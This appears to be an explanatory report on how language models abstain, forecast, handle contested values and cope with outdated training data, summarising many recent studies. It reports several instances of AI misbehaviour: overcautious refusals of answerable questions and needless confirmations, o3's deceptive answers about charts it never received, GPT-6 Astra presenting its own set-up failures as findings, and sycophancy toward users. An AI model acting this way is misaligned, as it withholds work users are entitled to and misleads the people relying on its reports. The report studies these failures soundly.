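*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss in a larger set of open models with up to 32 billion weights. On average, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining. The reasoning versions usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so most of the rest was unnecessary. People who took a similar test spent about as long on unanswerable questions as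 on answerable ones, and recognised them more often than the models did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw examples of both kinds first and had to say whether each question was answerable before typing an answer or explaining what was missing. The models were told only that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was.

A developer can recover some of the loss with instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question the user when a request was unclear or made a wrong assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention. Wagner's instruction to challenge false premises worked less well because it also made small models object to many sound questions.

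### Have newer models improved?

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three later ones on parts of it. One part consists of mathematical word problems with something left out. In an example, a man covers 400 kilometres by train and the rest by car in six and a half hours, or 200 kilometres by train and the rest by car in seven hours, but the problem does not give the total distance. (The older s1.1 had answered that the train goes at 80 kilometres an hour and the car at 100. With those speeds, using the car more would make the trip shorter, so the answer contradicts the problem whatever the distance.)

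| Model | Abstained, missing information | Challenged false premises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 62.3% | 66.7% |

None of the three models abstained on a word problem that could be solved. They were less precise at identifying false premises, and about a quarter of the questions that GPT-5.2 challenged had no false premise. The percentages appear to come from only about 100 questions in each part, so the order of the models means little. But all three accepted at least a third of the false premises.

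Tests of other tasks show similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers software agents, which carry out actions for a user rather than only answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held back in roughly half to two-thirds of the cases where they should have, depending on the model and the measure. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. Six leading models objected in 41.3% of cases when the requested object was not in the picture, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning made GPT-5.4, a recent commercial model, object less often, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found with older open models.

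### Taking one detail out of a question

Unanswerable questions may also be harder or more obscure than answerable ones, which makes the two groups difficult to compare. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Wrong with Confidence* by asking the same 142 factual questions in two forms. For example, they shortened a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of to "Of which tribe was this chief?" They put both forms to five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super.

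| Reply | Full question | Shortened question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for the detail or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Shortening the questions raised the error rate among the answers the models gave from 39% to 52%. Of the 469 cases in which a model answered both forms, 97 were right only with the full question and 20 only with the shortened one. The share of wrong answers across all questions barely changed because the models asked for the missing detail on some questions they would otherwise have got wrong, which offset the answers that went from right to wrong.

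Users would have had little warning that an answer was wrong. The wrong answers to shortened questions contained words such as "might" or "I think" 27% of the time, compared with 22% for full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions named the person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that something was missing. If the models had stated their assumptions, users could have corrected the wrong ones immediately.

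The set-up probably discouraged the models from asking questions. They were told to give accurate and concise answers, and those that could reason used their lowest setting. Some questions were cut more heavily than others, and some shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer. Fourteen of the full questions were defective because they referred to answer options that the models could not see. Without these, the error rates are 34% and 49%, so the effect remains.

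The study's two raters agreed closely, but both initially marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, the grading mistake that encourages guessing. A later check, done partly with an AI assistant, changed 247 labels, nearly all for shortened questions.

### Medical questions without a right option

Doctors often have to work with an incomplete history, and an assistant that fills in missing details could mislead them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time, GPT-5 19.2% and Llama 3 15.6%.

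This is weaker evidence about missing clinical information than it appears, because the researchers removed only the right answer and kept every detail about the patient. A doctor who recognised the condition would want to choose "none of the above", since "insufficient information" would be false. GPT-5 got the most original questions right, 83%, so it may often have identified the condition but had no correct option to choose. Its average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 on the original questions and 0.69 on the altered ones. It gave wrong answers with high confidence on 19% of the altered questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 3.

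In another experiment, the researchers kept all the options but added warnings that clinical details might be missing, although none were. The models' confidence hardly changed. The paper treats this as a failure, but a model that ignored the warning was right to do so.

MediQ, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, is closer to the real problem because its unanswerable questions leave out all information about the patient. Some of the 2024 models almost never abstained on these questions.

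### When details arrive one at a time

In a conversation, the user can supply what is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) wrote 423 conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. The tasks are school mathematics problems, short computer programs and sentences that must include certain facts. If the model asks a question, the user replies with the relevant detail.

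Four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights, left to themselves, answered too early in at least 92% of the conversations. The researchers compared this with several other policies, and counted how often the model had the right result at the end (in per cent):

| Policy | Qwen3.5 | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as usual | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Told to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
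| Ask at random moments | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Ask exactly when something is missing | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Restate all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

Asking at the right moment worked far better than asking at random, but it did not always beat replying as usual. It also cannot be used in practice, because it relies on the researchers' record of what was missing. Restating the user's messages does not require that record, and it improved on the usual replies for all four models. The main difficulty was evidently combining details scattered over many messages. Answering early did little harm to the final result, because the models usually revised their answers when more details arrived.

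However, the test scores only the end of the conversation. A correction two messages later does not help an owner who gave the dog a tablet after the first reply. The simulated user was also unusually cooperative, always answering to the point and never misunderstanding the question.

### Why models fill the gap

One explanation is that nearly every task in training has an answer, so models learn to produce one. The losses from reasoning training fit this explanation, since both of the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with their originals had learned by imitating worked solutions, which normally end in a result. Changing the training tasks tests the explanation more directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable, and penalized the models for continuing to reason after they had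 established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the models may do less well when the missing information is of an unfamiliar kind.

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained a commercial model in a similar way, removing important content from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. When asked about charts they had not received, the earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers to 87% of the questions and GPT-5 to 9%. On AbstentionBench, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways too, but the contrast between the two results suggests that a model can learn to report a missing image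 without becoming much better at recognizing unanswerable questions in general.

Another possible cause is that the people who rate answers dislike having their questions challenged. Research on preference data has found that raters tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. If this were the main cause, training on preferences should reduce abstention, but it raised abstention by 10 points in both sizes of Tülu. Tülu is only one series of models, and most of its preference labels came from a language model instead of people, so this result does not rule out the effect elsewhere.

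Guessing can also be sensible. Sadi's models were right 48% of the time when they answered a shortened question, even though they had to work out or assume its subject. The most likely reading is often the right one, as with the colleges in Rochester, and asking about it would be a nuisance. This explains why a useful assistant can still have a habit of filling gaps. It does not explain the answer about the Golden Gate Bridge, where no default was likely, or why the assumption went unstated when stating it would have taken only a few words.

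The answer format also affects whether models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of their datasets by deleting everything before the final question. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 95% of the school mathematics problems, which have no answer options, but on only 70% of the multiple-choice mathematics questions and 78% of the multiple-choice science questions. The subjects differ too, so the options may not be the only reason. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) changed only the answer format. It gave models an incomplete memory that contained an outdated value. The leading models never confidently gave a wrong value when they could reply in ordinary text, but they entered the outdated value 72% to 100% of the time when they had to fill in a number field. A form with no space for "unknown" can therefore make a model guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

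### Needless questions and refusals

A model that abstained on everything would score perfectly on unanswerable questions. The older models in AbstentionBench rarely abstained without reason, but some of the latest ones often do. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about changes in land use from satellite images and maps. When the evidence was insufficient, ten of the models recognised this in at least 30 of 36 attempts. Several recent OpenAI models also declined many questions that had an answer, mostly without opening an image.

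On 41 answerable questions that needed a map, each tried three times, the results for two OpenAI models work out as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |

Astra was almost never wrong when it answered, but it gave up 38 right answers to avoid 24 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, which is probably true for a drug dose but probably not for most questions about old maps. Some of the refusals were clearly avoidable. Astra declined all three attempts at 25 questions that required recognising something, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

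Caution varies widely, even between models from the same company. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions, two other ChatGPT models almost never abstained, and the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49%. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, since a model can lack the knowledge to choose the right option. But when a wrong answer replaced the right one, the eight models abstained only 5 percentage points more often on average. Abstention rates depended much more on the model than on whether the right answer was there.

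Assistants can also ask users too many questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking asked for unnecessary confirmations, and now tests later models for this alongside deceptive behaviour. An assistant that has the dog's weight and the prescribed dose per kilogram should calculate the dose without first asking whether the owner wants it to.

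## What happens when nobody knows the answer or people disagree about it?

A dog's owner can tell an assistant how much the dog weighs, but some questions depend on information that nobody has. A mathematician may ask whether an unproved conjecture is true, a voter may ask who will win the next election, and a student may ask whether it is wrong to eat meat. "Nobody knows" is a poor reply to all three, because further work might settle the conjecture, a forecaster can estimate each candidate's chance of winning, and the answer about meat depends partly on what the student values.

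### Unsolved problems

Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was true. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof worked out with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct. No training document contained this proof, so Claude cannot have recalled it.

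Models have helped to settle many less famous problems. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and now have a solution. For 55 of them, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. Fourteen of those solutions date from the first half of the year and 41 from July to September.

A collection of solved problems leaves out failed attempts. To see how often an attempt succeeds, Yao and colleagues tested seven AI agents without web access on 40 recently solved problems. The best agent solved 7 and the worst solved none, and most of the successes came from three problems with short solutions. The agents often gave up on the harder problems long before their time ran out. With web access, the best agent solved 27, but it nearly always fetched the published solution first.

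An assistant faced with an open problem can report that it is open or try to solve it. An attempt may take hours of computing and usually fails. If the assistant could estimate its chances of success well, a mathematician would know when an attempt was worth the computing time.

### Can a model predict which problems it will solve?

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On 12 August 2026, they had the model list 50 obscure conjectures and 50 that specialists would know in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and it gave a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web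 search, numerical computation and other copies to check the results.

One of the conjectures shows what a solution can look like. It stated that a certain weighted surface area, in which points far from the centre count for less, is below 2 for every convex shape in any number of dimensions. For a cube with *d* dimensions and sides of length 2*a*, the weighted area is

2*d* × e^(−*a*²/4) × erf(*a*/2)^(*d* − 1)

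where erf is a standard function found in most mathematical software. With *d* = 9 and *a* = 2.4, this comes to about 2.01, so the conjecture is false. The model found this counterexample while it was still preparing the list.

That made the problem useless for testing forecasts, and the researchers had to exclude seven more for the same reason. The model had solved one of these itself, and work published by others had already settled the other six. The model had correctly marked three of the eight solved problems as solved, but wrongly included the other five among the 97 it described as open.

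The researchers excluded another five conjectures because of faults in how the list stated them. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. The list had left a condition out of the other two, and the model exploited the omission. One of these says that, for any value of a parameter outside a given range, every function that satisfies a certain equation must be quadratic. The model set the parameter to 0, which makes the equation true of every function, and produced a function that isn't quadratic. This disproved the conjecture as written, but not as its authors had intended it.

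Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved 9. Later work by others settled 3 more, and 75 stayed open. The model's forecasts had implied about 54 successes:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

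On average, the forecasts were 51 percentage points too high. The Brier score, a common measure of such errors, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by giving every problem a 50% chance, and about 0.09 by giving every problem a 10% chance.

The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems than for estimating the model's chance of solving each one. Their AUROC was 0.71, so a problem the model solved had usually received a higher forecast than one it did not. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had given at least a 75% chance, far fewer than it forecast, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 attempts would have done well to choose the problems with the highest forecasts.

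Even the evidence that the model's ratings put the problems in a useful order is thin. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine successes came from only about six separate ideas. Eight of the nine were in the obscure half of the list. Khaitan and colleagues also do not report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made the ratings look informative.

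Some of the overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. If it picks 100 problems because its own estimates for them are high, many of those estimates will be too high, even if its estimates are right on average. But this could produce a drop from 62% to 10% only if the estimates were very inaccurate to begin with. Khaitan and colleagues give a more specific reason, that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. For example, it gave one conjecture about a curved surface an 85% chance and reduced it to the signs of two quantities, but it could not determine the signs, so the conjecture is still open.

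### Open-ended research

A conjecture at least makes clear what would count as an answer. Much research begins with a vaguer question, such as what to investigate or what a set of results means. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

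One of the mistakes resembles a hallucination on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading only the report would have wrongly blamed the models for a fault in the set-up.

Epoch repeated the tests a month later with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to have a model judge whether its own answer to an open question is good enough.

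*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, which measured originality more directly. Agents had to invent a technique for training AI models, and the researchers compared it with one from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. This is an early result involving only one technique, but it contrasts with the progress in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a bad idea immediately and the model can try again.

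### Future events

Nobody can know next year's weather, but a forecast can still be better or worse. Suppose that it rains on a given June day in one year out of five. A forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while ruling out rain scores 0.20 and saying 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster therefore does best by giving an honest probability, and gains nothing from false certainty or needless hedging.

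A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because an event with a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) therefore used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and to look up the outcomes afterwards. A person who checked 100 of the outcomes found four errors. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.207. All three models did clearly better than that, with the help of web research done beforehand.

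The forecasting platform Metaculus compares the ten best AI systems in its tournament with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's score against the professionals, where 0 would be a draw:

| Period | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
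| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 93% of the time. But individual professionals took the top four places on the combined ranking and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

Other contests in 2026 had similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the best models were probably level with people who have an outstanding forecasting record. AI systems finished first and second in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won before. de Neufville had written a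 year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind during the season, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result, but the scores are public.

These results come from specially built systems that search the web, and often from the average of several. A user who asks an ordinary assistant for a quick guess may get a much worse forecast. The score also depends on which systems are included. When Wilson combined all 274 AI entrants instead of the best ten, the team scored −12.08 against the professionals. The tournament's questions also close within months, so success on them is weak evidence that AI can forecast events decades away.

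Tests that reward models for declining to answer can undervalue good forecasts. AbstentionBench counts "Who will host the 2050 Olympics?" as a question that nobody can answer, and gives "I don't know" full credit. A list of likely hosts with well-judged probabilities would be more informative, but it can score no higher, and a grader might even count it as a failure to abstain. Such a test made more sense when models could not forecast. A fairer test would score the probabilities once the outcome is known, as Metaculus does, but for the 2050 Olympics that means waiting until the organisers choose a host. Until then, a grader can check that the model presents its guesses as guesses and gives reasons for them.

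### How many authors become one voice

Questions about values add another difficulty, because no later event will settle, for example, whether it is wrong to eat meat. The training text includes thousands of authors who disagree about it, and a model with only pretraining can imitate any of them. It will continue the first lines of a cattle farmers' newsletter with a defence of eating meat and those of a vegan blog with an attack on it. The context indicates what kind of author is writing, and the model has no reason to prefer one author's view over another's.

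Post-training removes most of these cues, because the model now always writes as the same assistant. It also makes some answers much more likely than others. When developers train a model on people's preferences between answers, they often add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. In the idealised version of this method, the odds of giving answer A over answer B become

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

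The raters' odds are the odds that a rater prefers A to B, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model originally gives the two answers equally often and 55% of raters prefer A. With β at 0.1, the odds of A become (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives answer A 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it gives A 98% of the time. Raters who are almost evenly divided can therefore produce a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

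Real training only approximates this formula, and developers also use other methods. The effect doesn't always favour one side of a dispute. If most raters prefer a balanced survey of the arguments about meat, the model will nearly always write a survey. Either way, its answer reflects the choices of the raters and the developer more closely than the range of opinion in the training text, so a user who gets the same answer ten times has learned little about how many people agree with it.

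### How alike are the answers?

Asking a second company's assistant may add little if it gives a similar answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often gave answers with much the same meaning to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. This similarity is a defect only if the question has many good answers.

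Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, sort questions by whether they lack a condition and by whether someone could list all the valid answers:

| | Valid answers can be listed | Valid answers are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Question lacks a condition | Which continent is the most diverse? | Why do people lie? |
| Question is complete | Who won the Nobel Prizes in 2025? | Write a poem about AI. |

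Every assistant should give the same names when asked about the Nobel Prizes. The most diverse continent depends on whether the user means languages, species or something else, so if a model always picks the same meaning, the user doesn't see that there was a choice. The question about lying has psychological, social and philosophical explanations, and no list of them would be complete. Many disputes also involve an unstated choice of meaning. Two people who disagree about whether a society is fair may agree on every figure but define "fair" differently.

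Kirsten and colleagues sampled repeated answers from ten models to measure how much of the range of possible answers the models cover. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the models in the paper's example gave only Euclid's in ten attempts. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Across the professions tested, the ten models together named between 2% and 24% of the people listed.

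The low percentages exaggerate the problem, since Wikipedia's lists include many people whom nobody would call famous. The repetition is a clearer problem. In ten answers to the same request, a model produced on average only two to four different valid names, and raising the temperature did not help much. Different models tended to give different names, so a user who consulted several would see somewhat more variety.

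Much of the missing variety appeared when the researchers asked for it. Every model gave more valid names in ten answers when the user kept asking for someone new, or asked for ten people at once, than when the user repeated the original question. But even when told to avoid all the names they had already given, models produced no new valid name in 22% of rounds, usually because they repeated one. Asking for more names also led some models to make errors, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

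These experiments count physicists and proofs, which are easy to count and unlikely to offend anyone if left out. They do not measure whether a model omits positions in a moral or political dispute, but they suggest a practical test. A user who wants to know what an answer has left out can ask for another position, and then another. The answers need checking because a model that has run out of real examples may start to invent them.

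### Do the answers change with the wording or the user?

An assistant with one default voice can still change its answer to match the user's views, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic models a short biography of an invented user, followed by a multiple-choice question on which that user would have a view. On questions about philosophy and research into language technology, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

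The tendency to agree with the user was about as strong in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. Learning to predict text can explain this on its own, because text that follows a statement of someone's beliefs usually agrees with them. Training on preference ratings can strengthen the tendency. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people comparing two answers were more likely to choose one that matched the user's views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

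A model's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied a popular political quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Models gave different answers when the researchers reworded the instructions, and their answers changed again when they could reply freely instead of choosing an option. A model's reported position on the political spectrum may therefore depend as much on the quiz as on the model.

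All these models are old, and developers have since trained their assistants to avoid flattering users, so the figures should not be applied to current ones. The method is still useful for checking an answer about a dispute. If the reply changes when the user claims the opposite opinion, it partly reflected the user's view, but a reply that stays the same may still be one-sided, because this check can't detect a constant bias.

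### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions on contested questions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets an objective point of view as the default, as in its example on taxing the wealthy. That example predates the October 2026 revision, but it is probably still a fair guide because Mowshowitz found little change in practice.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer its opinions on heated political questions. If a user asks directly for its opinion, Claude can politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one.

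In both documents, the call for balance doesn't apply where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth. Anthropic wants Claude to hold back its opinion mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. The companies differ more in how they describe the model than in what a user would see. OpenAI emphasises giving an objective account that helps users judge for themselves, while Anthropic accepts that Claude may have a view and treats not sharing it as professional discretion.

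### Should an assistant give its own view?

A student who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat may want the kind of judgement a thoughtful friend would give. A list of arguments leaves the student to do the hardest part, which is weighing them. Giving a view can also be more honest. A model's slant affects which arguments it includes and how well it puts them, and readers can discount an openly stated opinion more easily than a slanted survey. Balance is also not always a merit. In 1800, a balanced account of slavery would have given its defenders half the space, and people who merely surveyed the arguments did not deserve credit for it.

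The raters and the developer determine which view a model gives on a disputed question, often without intending to. If a small majority of raters favor one view, the model can end up giving that view almost every time. Readers can choose among hundreds of newspaper columnists, but a few assistants answer questions for more than a billion people, and the same slant would recur in all those conversations. If the model also tends to agree with its users, its opinion may only confirm what each of them already thought. These are strong reasons for a model to withhold its opinion, at least until someone asks for it.

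Surveying the positions avoids some of this and teaches the student more. Kirsten and colleagues cite the philosopher Zollman, who argues that a community that agrees too quickly can settle on an inferior theory, so considering several positions for a time leads to better results. But someone still has to judge which positions deserve to be included, and a model that keeps returning to Euclid and Einstein may keep returning to the same two familiar arguments about meat. Giving both sides equal space also misleads the reader if one has much better evidence.

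Holding back completely is the hardest approach to justify for most questions. It protects the developer from complaints and the user from undue influence, but the user learns nothing. It makes more sense for a direct request such as "Which party should I vote for?", where the assistant knows little about the user and a recommendation repeated across an electorate could affect the result. Even then, the assistant can explain how the parties differ on the issues the user cares about.

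How an assistant should answer depends largely on whether people disagree about facts or values, and most disputes involve both. On meat, an assistant can state plainly that pigs feel pain and that most adults can stay healthy on a well-planned diet without meat, then explain what follows from different values. Someone who thinks causing an animal serious pain needs a strong justification will find most factory farming hard to defend, while someone who objects only to the pain may accept meat from animals that lived well. Someone who thinks killing an animal for food is itself wrong will reject that meat too. This is a conditional answer, like telling the dog's owner to multiply the weight by five. The assistant takes a position on everything that evidence and logic can settle, and the student supplies their own values.

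## What happens when the world has changed since training?

An assistant whose training data ends before 20 November 2026 will probably say that nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. This answer was right until that day, and the assistant recalls it well because more than 160 years of mathematical writing describe the hypothesis as unproved. The assistant is not guessing, so remedies for guessing, such as comparing two answers or penalizing errors, do not help much.

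### Why a model has more than one cutoff

A developer has to stop collecting text before training a model on it. The declared cutoff is usually the date of the newest text collected, which does not show how much the model learned about the few months before that date. People go on writing about an event for years, first in news reports and later in encyclopedia articles, books and passing mentions. If an election took place a month before the cutoff, the training data contain only the first few weeks of this coverage. Models recall facts that appear often in their training data much better than rare ones, so their knowledge becomes patchy well before the declared date.

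Old pages also stay on the web after the facts change. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well each model predicted each version, and called the month with the best predictions the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama, an open model, had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

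The researchers searched the training data to find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia texts in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain a lot of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often fails to catch versions of an article that differ by only a few edits, or even just in spacing. Models trained on an older collection, the Pile, did match the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times.

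The effective cutoff can therefore differ from one subject to another. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone asks a model with a declared cutoff in 2023 for tax advice and gets the rules for 2022. The models they tested are old, but any large collection of web pages is likely to mix old and new versions.

### Finding the cutoff from outside

The method used on Wikipedia needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not release. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2. The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find where the average dropped sharply.

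| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
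| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For five of these six models, the declared cutoff is within about three months of the last drop in score. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose score last fell ten months before its declared cutoff. The models' own statements about their cutoffs are less reliable, probably because text written before a model existed cannot describe its training.

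Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial training run, after which the developer added a smaller amount of newer text. However, models from nine companies show a drop in the same month, so a change in the difficulty of the questions, or in a source of text that the companies share, seems more likely.

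The models also behaved differently after their last drop, although all were prompted to say "I don't know" instead of speculating. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the later questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and got most of the others wrong. Refusals can make a cutoff look earlier than it is, since a model may decline questions about a period that its training data cover.

### Does anything in the model mark a fact as old?

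Texts that call the Riemann hypothesis unproved give no indication of how long that will remain true, but a model might still contain some sign that a fact is likely to have changed. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in six open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They asked 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned something in a given year, and sorted the answers into five states. The examples come from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

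| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder from another period | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba, not Sharp |
| Obsolete current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf, not Shapiro |
| Stale recall | Yes | An earlier holder | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel, not Luis Enrique |
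| Confabulation | Yes | Someone not on record as a holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić, not Jelavić |

Like the answer about Pennsylvania, the answer about the Riemann hypothesis was right when training ended. Only the last state involves an invented answer, which means many outdated answers are not hallucinations in the usual sense of making something up.

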